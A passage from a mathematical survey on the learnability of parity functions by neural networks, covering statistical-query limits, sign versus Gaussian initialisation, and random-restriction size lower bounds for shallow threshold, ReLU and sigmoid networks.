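Learning from approximate averages also takes at least about n^k work. In the statistical-query model, a learner asks for the average over the examples of a function with values between −1 and 1, and gets an answer with an error of up to τ. The part of the answer that depends on K is the Fourier coefficient at K of some function whose values are also at most 1 in size. The squares of that function's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² candidate sets can have a coefficient of size τ or more. For every other set, the error can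 hide the dependence on K. Each query therefore tests at most 1/τ² candidates, so the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order n^k.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) restates the limit for gradient descent. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of steps, τ the gradient error and δ a probability. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of candidate sets, some parity leaves the first T steps unaffected with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, so parameters, steps and examples can partly replace one another.

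A single sign neuron has n weights and needs about n^(k−1) examples to reveal K, so the product of the two, about n^k, is already near the limit. Barak and colleagues' theorem uses about n^(k+1) examples to train a complete network to high accuracy. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, with a width that depends only on k. Such a network has about n weights, so training it takes about n^k queries, which matches the limit.

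Kou and colleagues also start from ±1 weights, but replace ReLU with the activation z^k. Its derivative, k·z^(k−1), is a polynomial of degree k − 1 in the inputs, so its coefficients of order k + 1 are zero. Those of order k − 1 have size k!, and ties do not matter. Each update shrinks every weight slightly, then moves it by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign, unless the gradient entry is below 0.1 · k! in size. In half of the neurons, on average, the relevant weights keep their starting values while all the others decay towards zero. In the rest, every weight decays. The method requires knowing k in advance, because the activation and the cut-off depend on it. They leave ReLU to future work.

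A wider network can also learn from fewer examples, but not if every neuron has dense sign weights, because the gradient entries are then the same sizes in every neuron. Edelman and colleagues instead give each neuron only s nonzero starting weights. With s = 11, a neuron that reads all four relevant inputs has a relevant majority coefficient of 0.027, which is 34 times as large as with 101 inputs. Reducing the sampling error to the size of the gradient then takes less than a thousandth as many examples. But only about one neuron in 12,400 reads all four. Such a neuron's gradient entries for the relevant inputs are also only 2.3 times as large as those for its other inputs, down from 32 times with 101 inputs. Edelman and colleagues prove that a width of order (n/s)^k reduces the number of examples to order n²(s/k)^(k−1) when s is larger than k.

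Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) show in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that such a trade-off is unavoidable for learners whose first layer cannot change until some gradient exceeds the error τ. For fixed k, the layer's effective width must be of order n^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors, and sparse neurons achieve this. Effective width is the number of dimensions needed to approximate the neurons' outputs after replacing each weight by its absolute value. A dense layer of ±1 neurons has an effective width of 1, however many neurons it contains.

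The limit assumes independent, uniform inputs. If a relevant input i has mean μ_i, its covariance with the label is (1 − μ_i²) times the product of the means of the other relevant inputs, or 0.094 for four inputs of mean 1/2. A learner can then find the relevant inputs one at a time. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that about n² examples suffice for any function of a fixed number of inputs when the means are drawn at random. Inputs that follow a random walk also help, because a change of label from one example to the next means that a relevant input has flipped. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) shows that a ReLU network trained with a loss that exploits this learns any parity of fixed order in about n steps.

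### Other starting weights

Barak and colleagues prove their theorem on two-layer networks only for sign weights, because they have an exact formula only for majority. For Gaussian and uniform weights, they computed the gaps at n = 15 by enumerating all inputs, and a non-negligible share of neurons had gaps comparable to majority's. A proof for these weights would need an upper bound on the coefficients of order k + 1 and a lower bound on those of order k − 1. They call the lower bound Fourier anti-concentration and leave it as an open problem.

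Littlewood-Offord anti-concentration bounds a gate's Fourier coefficients from above but does not give a lower bound. For any input i in A, the gate's Fourier coefficient at A is, in absolute value, at most half the influence of input i, and so at most Q(T, 2|w_i|)/2, where T is the weighted sum of the other inputs. This limit does not depend on the order of the coefficient. For 101 weights of ±1 it is 0.040, while the true sizes are 0.0004 at order 3 and 0.00001 at order 5.

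The first gradient can carry no signal even when Q is small. If the weights are the halving sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... and there is no bias, each possible total has probability 1/2^n, but the gate depends only on the first input. All of the gate's coefficients of order 2 or more are therefore zero, so for k ≥ 3 the first gradient is zero for every weight.

The normal approximation suggests the right answer but doesn't prove it. If it were exact, the gate's coefficient at a set of three inputs would be 0.40 times the product of their weights, divided by ‖w‖³. But for 101 inputs the Berry-Esseen theorem, with the constant 0.56, cannot bound the error in a probability by less than 0.056, which is more than 100 times the coefficient. The relevant coefficients are of the same order as this error bound, 1/√n, only for k = 2. In that case Glasgow's lower bound on the probability of a short interval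 is exactly a lower bound on first-order coefficients.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) show that the average of ĝ(A)² over Gaussian weights is less than 6 exp(−|A|/4), which is useful only for large sets. They write the square as an average over two independent inputs x and x′. For fixed x and x′, the gate is on for both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between them. This probability is a power series in the inputs' inner product, and all terms of degree below |A| average to zero.

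For small sets we can evaluate the series directly. With n = 101, the root-mean-square coefficients are 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ at order 3 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at order 5, the same to two digits as for sign weights. This agrees with the experiments, but a few exceptional neurons can make a mean square large. If we also had a matching upper bound on the average fourth power, the Paley-Zygmund method would give a lower bound on the coefficients for a fixed share of neurons. A proof would also have to compare the relevant coefficients with those of all the other inputs at once. If training uses small batches, it would have to follow the weights after the first step as well.

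Gaussian and sign weights no longer give similar results when A contains most of the inputs. The bound for Gaussian weights is then exponentially small, while the majority's coefficient can be of order 1/√n. For the parity of all inputs, Abbe and colleagues found that the choice of starting weights determines whether gradient descent succeeds.

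## Learning the parity of all inputs: sign weights against Gaussian weights

The parity of all d inputs has only one candidate set, so the statistical-query limit, which depends on the number of candidate sets, does not apply. Yet gradient descent on ordinary networks fails to learn this parity once d is moderately large, as Shoshani and Shamir point out. Gradient descent does learn it when the initial weights are random signs. The signal then comes from the atoms of a Rademacher sum, which caused ties and unstable gates in earlier sections.

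### How strongly one neuron correlates with the parity

Let χ(x) = x_1x_2···x_d be the full parity, and consider a ReLU neuron with weights w_1, ..., w_d and no bias. Let c(w) be the average of χ(x) · ReLU(w_1x_1 + ... + w_dx_d) over all sign inputs. Under the correlation loss −y·f(x) with y = χ(x), the average gradient for the neuron's output weight is −c(w), so that weight does not change in the first step if c(w) is zero.

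Suppose the weights are ±1 and d is even. Replacing each x_i by w_ix_i multiplies c(w) by w_1w_2···w_d, which changes at most its sign, so we may assume that every weight is 1. Let T = x_3 + ... + x_d, and average over x_1 and x_2 first. When these two inputs agree, their product is +1 and the total is T + 2 or T − 2. When they differ, their product is −1 and the total is T. The average of x_1x_2 · ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + T) is therefore

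[ReLU(T + 2) − 2 ReLU(T) + ReLU(T − 2)] / 4.

This second difference is zero unless ReLU bends strictly between T − 2 and T + 2. Since T is even, that happens only at T = 0, where the value is 1/2. A tie among the other d − 2 inputs means that exactly (d − 2)/2 of them are −1, so their product is the same for every tied pattern and nothing cancels. Hence

|c(w)| = ½ · P(T = 0) = ½ · C(d − 2, (d − 2)/2) / 2^(d−2).

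The probability of a tie is Erdős's extremal value for d − 2 coefficients, the largest atom his theorem allows.

For d = 2, the input (+1, +1) has parity +1 and output 2, and the other three inputs give output 0. The average is 2/4 = 1/2, as the formula predicts. For d = 4, the all-plus pattern contributes +4, and the four patterns with one minus sign contribute −2 each. All other outputs are 0, so the average is −4/16 = −1/4, which also has the predicted size. The size of the correlation is 0.040 for d = 100 and about 0.40/√d for large d.

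Shoshani and Shamir derive the same formula from the majority function. When one input flips, half the change in the ReLU output is the 0/1 majority vote of the other inputs, so c(w) equals a top-order Fourier coefficient of majority.

The bias affects the correlation by moving the bend. If d is odd and there is no bias, T = 1 and T = −1 contribute equal amounts with opposite signs, so the correlation is zero. A bias of −1 makes it 0.040 for d = 101. For d = 100, a bias of 1 cuts the correlation from 0.040 to 0.0004.

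Large atoms are not enough, since all the sign patterns that share a total must also have the same product. This holds whenever the weights are odd integers, because flipping one input changes the total by twice an odd number, so the total's remainder after division by 4 determines the parity. It can fail if a single weight is 2. With weights 2, 1 and 1, the totals 2 − 1 − 1 and −2 + 1 + 1 are both zero, but the signs multiply to 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

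### From one gradient step to a trained network

Abbe and colleagues use this correlation to prove a learning theorem. Their network has m hidden neurons with fixed random sign weights, and its output weights start at zero. After one step of gradient descent on the correlation loss with learning rate γ, the output weight of neuron k is γ·c(w_k). The output weights all have the same size, and the product of a neuron's hidden weights determines the sign of its output weight.

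Now fix an input x and treat the hidden weights as random. The products w_ix_i are again independent random signs, so the calculation above applies a second time, with weights and inputs exchanging roles. The network's average output on x is

γ · m · c² · χ(x), where c is the common size of the correlations.

The average has the correct sign on every input, so errors come only from random fluctuation around it, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds. If R is the largest possible activation, a given input gets the wrong sign with probability at most exp(−mc²/(2R²)). A width m of order dR²/c² is therefore enough for the network to be right on all 2^d inputs with high probability.

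For ReLU, R is about d and c² is of order 1/d, so order d⁴ neurons suffice. Clipping ReLU at 5 makes R constant and leaves c² of order 1/d, so order d² neurons suffice. With d = 100 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the Hoeffding bound gives a sufficient number of about 900 million neurons for ReLU and 2.5 million for clipped ReLU.

The ReLU count is too high, because a typical activation is about √d, far below the maximum of d. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the largest value, lowers the requirement to order d³, or about 4.7 million neurons for d = 100. This agrees with experiments in which Abbe and colleagues trained only the output layer, with batches of 1,024 examples. A width of order d² gave perfect accuracy with clipped ReLU but not with ReLU, and they suggest that d³ or d^3.5 may be enough for ReLU.

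The one-step result also holds with Gaussian noise in the gradient, with standard deviation up to order c²/R. Stochastic gradient descent works with batches of any size, including one. On the order of (R/c)⁴(d + log m) steps are enough, which is about d³ for clipped ReLU and d⁷ for ReLU.

The theorem for the hinge loss is closer to ordinary training, since both layers train, each step uses a single example, and the examples can come from any distribution on sign inputs. With order d⁴ ReLU neurons and a learning rate of at most order d^(−3.5), at most order d³ updates change the weights. In the proof, the random hidden layer makes the two classes linearly separable before training. Because the learning rate is small, the hidden weights move too little to change this.

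### Leaving out a few inputs

The method also learns the parity of d − a inputs for any fixed a, without prior information about which inputs are irrelevant. The correlation is smaller, however, because the ignored inputs act like random biases. For a = 1 and d = 100, a bias of −2 puts the bend at T = 2. The ignored input is +1 or −1, so the relevant inputs sum to 1 or 3. These two cases have opposite products, so their contributions cancel except for the difference between their probabilities. The correlation falls from 0.040 to 0.0008.

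In general, each further pair of ignored inputs shrinks the correlation by another factor of d, and the correlation has order d^(−1/2−⌈a/2⌉), where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. Abbe and colleagues prove that order d^(4+2⌈a/2⌉) ReLU neurons suffice, or d⁶ when one or two inputs are ignored. They allow two possible biases for each neuron, a + 2 and a + 2.1, because the correlation cannot be too small at both. Earlier, Abbe and Boix-Adsera had shown only that a network with sign weights beats guessing on such targets by a small margin.

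### Why Gaussian weights give almost no signal

With Gaussian weights, the pre-activation is also close to zero on a share of inputs of order 1/√d. But inputs with nearly equal weighted sums now include both parities, and their contributions cancel almost completely.

This is why Shoshani and Shamir's bound on the average squared Fourier coefficient of a Gaussian neuron's gate at a set S, 6 exp(−|S|/4), is so small for large sets. In their power series in x·x′/d, where x and x′ are two independent inputs, only the powers from |S| upwards remain. By Hoeffding's inequality, |x·x′| is exponentially unlikely to exceed d/1.3. When it doesn't, every remaining power is at most 1.3^(−|S|), which is smaller than exp(−|S|/4).

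Gates without a bias have nonzero coefficients only at odd orders, apart from their average, so we compare the two kinds of weights at |S| = 101. A majority gate on 101 inputs has a coefficient of size 0.040. For Gaussian weights, the root mean square is at most 0.000008, so by Markov's inequality fewer than one neuron in 15,000 has a coefficient above 0.001. When S contains every input, the actual root mean square is about 10^(−16). The mean square is an average over pairs (x, x′), and almost all of it comes from pairs in which x′ is nearly equal or opposite to x. These pairs have a probability of order 2^(−d).

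The same averaging applies to c(w). For d = 100 and Gaussian weights of variance 1, the average of c(w)² is about 2 × 10^(−33), compared with 0.0016 for sign weights.

### From small gradients to a hardness theorem

A small gradient at the start does not by itself prevent learning, since training might move the weights to a place where the gradient is large, such as weights of ±1. To rule out such a move, both papers add independent Gaussian noise to every step and compare the real training run with one that receives no information about the labels.

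Abbe and colleagues measure the information in the gradient by the gradient alignment. This is the squared distance between the average gradient for the true labels and the average gradient for labels chosen by coin tosses, averaged over the random weights. Under the correlation loss, coin-toss labels give an average gradient of zero, so the comparison run, which they call the junk flow, only adds noise to the starting weights. The junk flow's accuracy is exactly 1/2 by symmetry.

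At each step, the distribution of the real weights can drift away from that of the junk flow by at most half the length of the gradient divided by the noise level τ. If the alignment is at most ε everywhere along the junk flow, then after T steps

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + T√ε/(2τ).

This inequality holds for any input distribution and any network with a linear output layer. It is easy to apply to Gaussian weights, because adding Gaussian noise only rescales their distribution, so a bound at initialization covers the whole junk flow. For 100 inputs, 1,000 ReLU neurons without biases and standard scaling of the weights, √ε is about 10^(−15). A million steps with noise of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01 then raise the accuracy by less than one in a million.

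Abbe and colleagues prove in this way that two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian weights cannot learn the parity of d/2 or more inputs unless the width, the number of steps or the learning rate is exponentially large in d, or the noise is exponentially small. Otherwise, the accuracy stays exponentially close to 1/2.

Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar theorem for any fixed parity. With n neurons and T steps, they require |S| to be at least 72 times the logarithm of 5nd·σ²(T + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of both the starting weights and the noise in each step. A second, similar condition is usually weaker. The loss then stays within exp(−|S|/18) of zero with high probability, although a network of |S| + 1 neurons can represent the parity exactly and reach a loss of −1. The constants are far from practical, since with 1,000 neurons, σ = 0.1 and a million steps, the theorem applies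 only to parities of about 1,800 inputs or more.

The analysis also covers the squared loss, but only for a single ReLU neuron. The quadratic part of that loss pulls the weights towards zero equally in every direction, so their distribution stays nearly symmetric. By the correlation formula above, for even |S| ≥ 4, some neuron has a loss at least 1/(8|S|²) below the trivial loss of 1. A trained neuron improves on the trivial loss by only an exponentially small amount unless training is exponentially long.

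### Why the positive and negative results agree

Both results depend on the average of c(w)². Whenever the weights are independent and symmetric around zero, the average output after one step is γ·m·(average of c(w)²)·χ(x). The output layer's share of the gradient alignment is m times the average of c(w)². This average is of order 1/d for sign weights and exponentially small for Gaussian weights.

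The theorems differ in what they assume about training:

| Result | Starting weights | Loss | Weights that train | Added gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues, learning | Random signs | Correlation | Output layer | Allowed up to order c²/R |
| Abbe and colleagues, learning | Random signs with noise up to order 1/d | Hinge | Both layers | None |
| Abbe and colleagues, failure | Gaussian, or random signs with large noise | Correlation | Both layers | Required, but can be very small |
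| Shoshani and Shamir, failure | Gaussian | Correlation | Both layers | Required, as large as the starting weights |
| Shoshani and Shamir, failure | Gaussian | Squared, one neuron | All | Required, as large as the starting weights |

The learning theorems for the correlation loss allow any activation whose correlation with the parity is not too small. The hinge-loss theorem and the failure theorems for parities are about ReLU. Neither paper proves failure for the hinge loss, or for the squared loss with more than one neuron, because in those cases random labels produce gradients of their own and the comparison run is no longer a plain random walk. For the hinge loss, Abbe and colleagues estimated the alignment of one neuron after two and five steps on random labels and found that it had not grown.

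The question is also open for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with small batches. Its noise depends on the weights and varies with direction, so Shoshani and Shamir's argument does not cover it.

### Sign weights with added noise

Weights of the form r + σg, where r is a random sign and g is a standard normal variable, lie between the two extremes. Abbe and colleagues prove that the full parity remains learnable with the hinge loss when σ is at most a small constant divided by d. They also prove that training on the correlation loss fails when σ is above some constant, which they do not compute. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they extend the 1/d range to almost-full parities, but in the main text they restrict the hinge-loss result to the full parity.

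The limit 1/d comes from a worst-case step in the proof. The noise changes a pre-activation by about 0.8σ√d on average, and the proof allows for all these changes to reduce the margin. The average change must then stay below the margin per neuron, which is about 0.2/√d. Independent changes mostly cancel, so the true limit should be higher.

We can estimate it with a product formula like the one for the characteristic function. Writing |z| as an integral of (1 − cos uz)/u² gives, for even d,

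|c(w)| = (1/π) · |∫ sin(w_1u) · sin(w_2u) ··· sin(w_du) / u² du|, with u from 0 to infinity.

For sign weights, every sine has size 1 at u = π/2, 3π/2 and so on, and these peaks produce the correlation of 0.40/√d. Averaging over the noise multiplies each of the d sines by exp(−σ²u²/2), so the main peak, at π/2, is multiplied by about exp(−1.23σ²d). The table shows the size of the resulting average correlation.

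| Noise σ | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.0098 | 0.0020 |
| 0.2 | 0.0046 | 0.00030 | 0.0000018 |

The correlation stays of order 1/√d as long as σ is at most a constant times 1/√d, a range that extends far beyond the proven limit of order 1/d. In that range, the one-step argument for the output layer still works with a polynomial number of neurons. It also works for σ of order √(log d/d), where the correlation is smaller by a power of d. But for any fixed σ > 0, the average of c(w)² shrinks exponentially in d.

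These estimates concern only the first gradient of the output weights. A proof that training fails for every constant σ must also bound the gradients of the hidden weights along the whole junk flow. The estimates also don't show whether later steps could make training succeed under the hinge loss. For the correlation loss and one threshold neuron, Abbe and colleagues computed the alignment numerically, and it appeared to fall faster than any inverse power of d for every σ > 0 they tried.

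### Experiments with other starting weights

Abbe and colleagues tested a deeper network than their theorems cover, with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU neurons. They trained all layers on the hinge loss with batches of 64 and repeated each run with seven random seeds. They rescaled the starting weights so that every distribution had the same variance. With 50 inputs, test accuracy fell as the noise level σ grew, but the network still learned somewhat at σ = 0.1 and 0.2. With 100, 150 and 200 inputs, it did not learn at these noise levels. The pattern was the same whether they trained on fresh examples or a fixed training set, and a two-layer network with the squared loss behaved similarly.

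They also tried other distributions with 50 inputs. Adding uniform noise to the signs gave similar results to Gaussian noise, and the network learned at σ = 0.1 but not at σ = 1. Setting a fifth, a third or a half of the weights to zero prevented learning, and so did drawing weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

The product formula explains both failures, at least in the first layer. A weight of zero makes one sine zero for every u, so the neuron has no correlation with the full parity. With weights of size 1 and 2, the sines are never all near 1 in size at the same u, because sin 2u is zero at π/2, where sin u peaks. With 25 weights of each size, the correlation is below 0.0001, compared with 0.057 for sign weights. By the same reasoning, weights of ±1 and ±3 should keep a correlation of order 1/√d, since every sine has size 1 at π/2. Abbe and colleagues did not test that choice.

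The formula is also relevant to Shoshani and Shamir's conjecture that a gate's coefficients are exponentially small unless its weights are close to certain structured vectors. For the ReLU correlation, the product of sines can be large only if, for some u, nearly all the numbers w_iu are close to odd multiples of π/2, so nearly all the weights must be close to odd multiples of a common number. The least common denominator is used to find the same kind of structure, but with all whole numbers in place of odd ones.

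The starting distribution mattered much less for sparse parities. On parities of three and five out of 50 inputs, Abbe and colleagues saw no significant difference between sign weights, perturbed sign weights and Gaussian weights. Finding the relevant inputs is the slow part of those tasks.

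## Random restrictions and the size of shallow networks

The preceding sections were about which functions gradient descent can find. Some functions need many neurons whatever the weights are. Proving this requires ruling out every choice of weights for a smaller network, and Erdős's theorem is useful here because its bound depends only on how many weights are large.

The simplest networks here have a hidden layer of threshold neurons and a threshold output neuron, which may also read the inputs directly. Their size is the number of neurons (called gates in this literature) or the number of connections (wires). About 2^n hidden neurons are enough to compute any function of n sign inputs. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, gave the first explicit functions that need far more than n neurons. Before that, it was not known whether O(n) neurons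 suffice for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

### The restriction lemma

Divide the n inputs into p blocks of equal size. In each block, choose one input at random to stay free, and give every other input a random sign. This partial assignment is a random restriction. A neuron is undecided if the free inputs can still change its output. Otherwise it has become a constant, and we can remove it from the network. Kane and Williams prove that, for any weights, any bias and any division into equal blocks,

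P(the neuron is undecided) ≤ C·p/√n.

Let T be the weighted sum of the fixed inputs and F the sum of |w_i| over the free inputs. As the free inputs vary, the pre-activation has minimum T + b − F and maximum T + b + F. The neuron is therefore undecided exactly when T + b lies in [−F, F), an interval of length 2F.

We cannot apply Erdős's theorem directly to this interval, because its length depends on which weights stay free. If one weight is n and the others are 1, the neuron is undecided whenever the large weight is free, whatever signs the other inputs get. The lemma holds because any given large weight rarely stays free, so the proof has to average over the choice of free inputs as well as the signs.

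Number the weights from largest to smallest in absolute value, and cut the interval into pieces, one of length 2|w_i| for each free input i. By the version of Erdős's theorem for k large coefficients, T + b lands in that piece with probability at most 0.80/√f_i, where f_i is the number of fixed weights at least as large as |w_i|. There are two cases:

- **For every free input i, at least half of the first i weights are fixed.** Then f_i is at least i/2, and the piece has probability at most 1.13/√i.
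- **For some free input i, more than half of the first i weights are free.** Each of these free weights has a number j ≤ i, so the sum of 1/√j over all free inputs exceeds (i/2)/√i, which is at least 1/2. Twice that sum exceeds 1, so it is a valid bound on any probability.

In both cases, for a given set of free inputs,

P(undecided) ≤ 2 · (sum of 1/√i over the free inputs i).

Each input stays free with probability p/n, and the sum of 1/√i for i from 1 to n is at most 2√n. Averaging over the free inputs gives the lemma with C = 4.

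The order p/√n is correct, because equal weights attain it. With n = 10,000, p = 10, weights of 1 and no bias, the neuron is undecided when T is one of the ten even numbers from −10 to 8. This has probability 0.080, compared with the bound of 0.4. For p = 1, the probability that the neuron is undecided is the average influence of an input, which the bound on total sensitivity already limits to 1/√n.

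### Neurons with few connections

Counting wires requires a better estimate of how often neurons with few inputs stay undecided. A neuron with a single input stays undecided with probability p/n, which is too high for the argument below. But when it does, it outputs its input or the input's negation, so a direct wire can replace it. The only neurons that cause a problem are therefore those that read at least two free inputs and remain undecided.

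Suppose a neuron reads w inputs. The probability that a given one of them is free along with another is at most both p/n and w(p/n)², and hence at most √w·(p/n)^(3/2), the geometric mean of the two. Multiplying by 2/√i and summing over the w inputs gives

P(harmful) ≤ 4w(p/n)^(3/2).

This bound is proportional to w, so adding it over all neurons gives a bound in terms of the total number of wires.

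### Approximating parity

The quickest application is to networks that agree with the parity of all n inputs on 99 per cent of input patterns. With two blocks, two inputs stay free, and parity becomes their product, up to sign. If no hidden neuron is harmful, the whole network reduces to a single threshold neuron on these two inputs, which disagrees with parity on at least one of the four patterns.

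A network with an error of 1 per cent can collapse in at most 4 per cent of restrictions. The average number of harmful neurons is therefore at least 0.96. Since each neuron is harmful with probability at most 8/√n, the network must have at least 0.12√n neurons. The same argument with the second estimate gives at least 0.085·n^(3/2) wires.

Both orders of growth are right. Let hidden neuron j output 1 if at least j inputs equal +1, and 0 otherwise. The output of neuron j minus that of neuron j + 1 is 1 when exactly j inputs equal +1, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds these differences for every second j within about 1.3√n of n/2, a range that covers 99 per cent of input vectors. For n = 10,000 this takes about 260 hidden neurons, while the lower bound is 12.

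Parity is therefore too easy to give an average-case bound above √n. To prove a larger bound, Kane and Williams use a function that contains one much harder than parity.

### Andreev's function

Alexander Andreev introduced his function in 1987 to prove lower bounds for formulas. It has n = 2·2^k inputs. The first 2^k form a table, and the other 2^k are split into k equal blocks (ignoring rounding). The parities of the blocks form a k-bit address, and the output is the table entry at that address. With k = 4, for example, the 32 inputs consist of a table of 16 entries and four blocks of four inputs each.

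A random restriction leaves one input free in each of the k blocks. Each block's parity then equals that input or its negation, and the remaining function uses these k parities as the address for a lookup in the table. Since the table is arbitrary, we can choose it to make this any function of k inputs, including the one that needs the largest network.

To estimate the worst case, we count the functions that small networks can compute. Fix r functions h_1, ..., h_r of k sign inputs, each with values 0 and 1. For any threshold neuron that reads them, r + 1 numbers determine the function it computes: the number of inputs x that it accepts (those for which it outputs 1) and, for each j, the number of accepted inputs with h_j(x) = 1.

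Suppose two neurons had the same record but computed different functions. Let A be the set of inputs that only the first accepts, and B the set that only the second accepts. Since the records are equal, A and B have the same size and the same total of every h_j. The first neuron's weighted sum therefore has the same total over A as over B. But the sum reaches the threshold at every input in A and at none in B, so its total over A must be larger, a contradiction. Each recorded number lies between 0 and 2^k, so there are at most (2^k + 1)^(r+1) functions.

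Applied to the inputs themselves, this bounds the number of functions of a single neuron by (2^k + 1)^(k+1). A network with s hidden neurons, whose output neuron may also read the k inputs, can then compute at most

(2^k + 1)^(s(k+2) + k + 1)

functions. There are 2^(2^k) functions in all, so almost all of them need about 2^k/(k(k + 2)) hidden neurons. For k = 20, that is about 2,380.

The lower bound follows by combining the two steps. Take any network with s hidden neurons that computes Andreev's function, and put a hard function in the table. The restriction acts on n/2 inputs, so it leaves on average at most 4ks/√(n/2) hidden neurons undecided, and some restriction leaves no more than the average. The remaining network still computes the hard function, so

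4ks/√(n/2) ≥ (n/2)/(k(k + 2)), approximately.

Solving for s gives a lower bound of order n^(3/2)/(log n)³. The estimate for wires similarly gives a lower bound of order n^(5/2)/(log n)^(7/2) on their number.

For k = 20 the function has about 2.1 million inputs, and the bound is about 30,500 hidden neurons. Counting alone gives 2,380, so the restriction improves the bound by a factor of 12.8. However, the logarithms weaken the bound, and with these constants it does not exceed the number of inputs until k = 38, when there are about 550 billion inputs.

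Kane and Williams also prove versions of both bounds for networks that only do better than guessing. If a network agrees with Andreev's function on a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs, with ε well above √(log n/n), the bounds shrink by a factor of ε³. Two factors of ε arise because a fixed function agrees with a random table on that fraction of inputs with probability at most exp(−2ε²2^k). The third arises because the restriction must now succeed with probability close to 1, instead of just once.

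The smallest depth-two network for Andreev's function has between n^(3/2) and n³ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound comes from Kane and Williams, who construct a network with O(n³/log n) neurons. With a third layer, O(n) neurons are enough, even if each takes an unweighted majority vote of its inputs or their negations. Such a network computes the k parities once, compares the address they form with each of the 2^k table positions, and checks whether the matching entry is 1. Andreev's function therefore separates depth two from depth three, but it cannot give a superlinear lower bound for depth three.

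### Three layers

Suppose a network's output neuron takes an unweighted majority vote of M depth-two networks, and the vote is right on every input. Then on each input more than half of the voters are right, so by averaging, at least one voter is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + 1/(2M) of inputs. To rule out such a network for a function, it is enough to show that no small depth-two network predicts the function even slightly better than guessing.

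Andreev's function fails this test because a random table contains unequal numbers of the two values. The imbalance is typically of order 1/√n, so always outputting the more common value beats guessing by that margin.

Kane and Williams fix this by using an error-correcting code to expand the n table inputs into a table of about n^16 entries, which lengthens the address to 16 log₂ n parities. Any two different settings of the n inputs give tables that agree on a fraction 1/2 + O(n^(−7)) of the entries, so any fixed function can beat guessing by more than order n^(−3.5) on at most O(n^7) of the 2^n tables. Networks with well below n/(log n)² hidden neurons together compute only 2^(o(n)) functions, so there is some table on which none of them beats guessing by more than order n^(−3.5).

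If the original network had fewer than order n^(3/2)/(log n)³ neurons, then after we fix that table and apply a restriction, few enough hidden neurons remain that every voter's advantage is too small for the vote to be correct. The vote needs at least one voter with an advantage of at least 1/(2M), which is larger than order n^(−3.5). This contradiction proves that the new function, which a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, needs at least order n^(3/2)/(log n)³ neurons. The corresponding wire bound is again n^(5/2)/(log n)^(7/2).

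Kane and Williams bound each voter's advantage only after the restriction. Before it, they cannot rule out an advantage of order 1/√n, because there may be a probability of about 1/√n that the restriction simplifies no hidden neuron.

### ReLU neurons

A hidden ReLU neuron's output depends on the size of its pre-activation, so it can still vary after a restriction that would make a threshold neuron constant. But if the pre-activation keeps the same sign for all values of the free inputs, the ReLU neuron either outputs 0 or computes a linear function of those inputs. The output neuron can compute that function directly from the inputs, so the ReLU neuron can be removed. It remains only when a threshold neuron with the same weights is not constant, so the restriction lemma applies unchanged.

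Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, used this observation to show that Andreev's function needs at least order n^(1−δ) hidden ReLU neurons, for any fixed δ > 0, when the output is a threshold neuron and the weights are unrestricted. The exponent is lower than Kane and Williams's because Mukherjee and Basu counted functions using a general bound whose exponent grows with the square of the number of neurons. A random table therefore forces only about √n neurons to survive, instead of about n.

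The record-counting argument avoids this loss. For k inputs in {0,1}, let g_j(x) be 1 if ReLU neuron j is on and 0 otherwise. The output neuron applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the functions g_j(x) and g_j(x)·x_i and the inputs x_i. Each g_j is a threshold function, so there are at most (2^k + 1)^(s(k+1)) choices for all the g_j together. Once they are fixed, the output is a threshold function of s(k + 1) + k fixed functions with values 0 and 1, so the output neuron can compute at most (2^k + 1)^(s(k+1)+k+1) different functions.

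The exponent is again linear in s, and only about twice as large as for threshold neurons. Bounds of order n^(3/2)/(log n)³ neurons and n^(5/2)/(log n)^(7/2) wires therefore hold for hidden ReLU neurons too. The wire estimate also holds because a ReLU neuron that has a single free input bit is a linear function of that bit.

### Sigmoid neurons

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends the depth-three bound to networks of sigmoid neurons whose weights are at most a power of n. The bound also requires the network's final output to separate the two classes of inputs by a gap of at least an inverse power of n.

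A restricted sigmoid neuron does not become constant. If its pre-activation is the sum of the inputs divided by n², for example, the free inputs still change its output by about 1/n². The next layer can multiply that difference by a weight of n², so the change is not negligible.

Approximating the sigmoid by a step function and applying the restriction lemma to each step gives no useful bound if the error must be smaller than every fixed power of 1/n. The approximation then needs more than √n steps, each of which can be undecided with probability of order p/√n, so the sum of these probabilities is too large.

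Approximating each piece of the curve by a polynomial instead of a constant solves this problem. The cut points lie at spacing 1/t between −a and a, where t is a whole number, q is the degree of the polynomial, and a = (q + 1) ln t. Each cut point defines a threshold neuron. If the restriction fixes the output of every threshold neuron, the pre-activation stays within one gap or beyond one end, whatever the free inputs are. Beyond the ends, the sigmoid is within e^(−a) = t^(−(q+1)) of 0 or 1. Within a gap, its Taylor polynomial of degree q is accurate to the same t^(−(q+1)). The neuron is therefore close to a polynomial of degree q in the free inputs, except with probability of order p·t·(q + 1)·ln t/√n.

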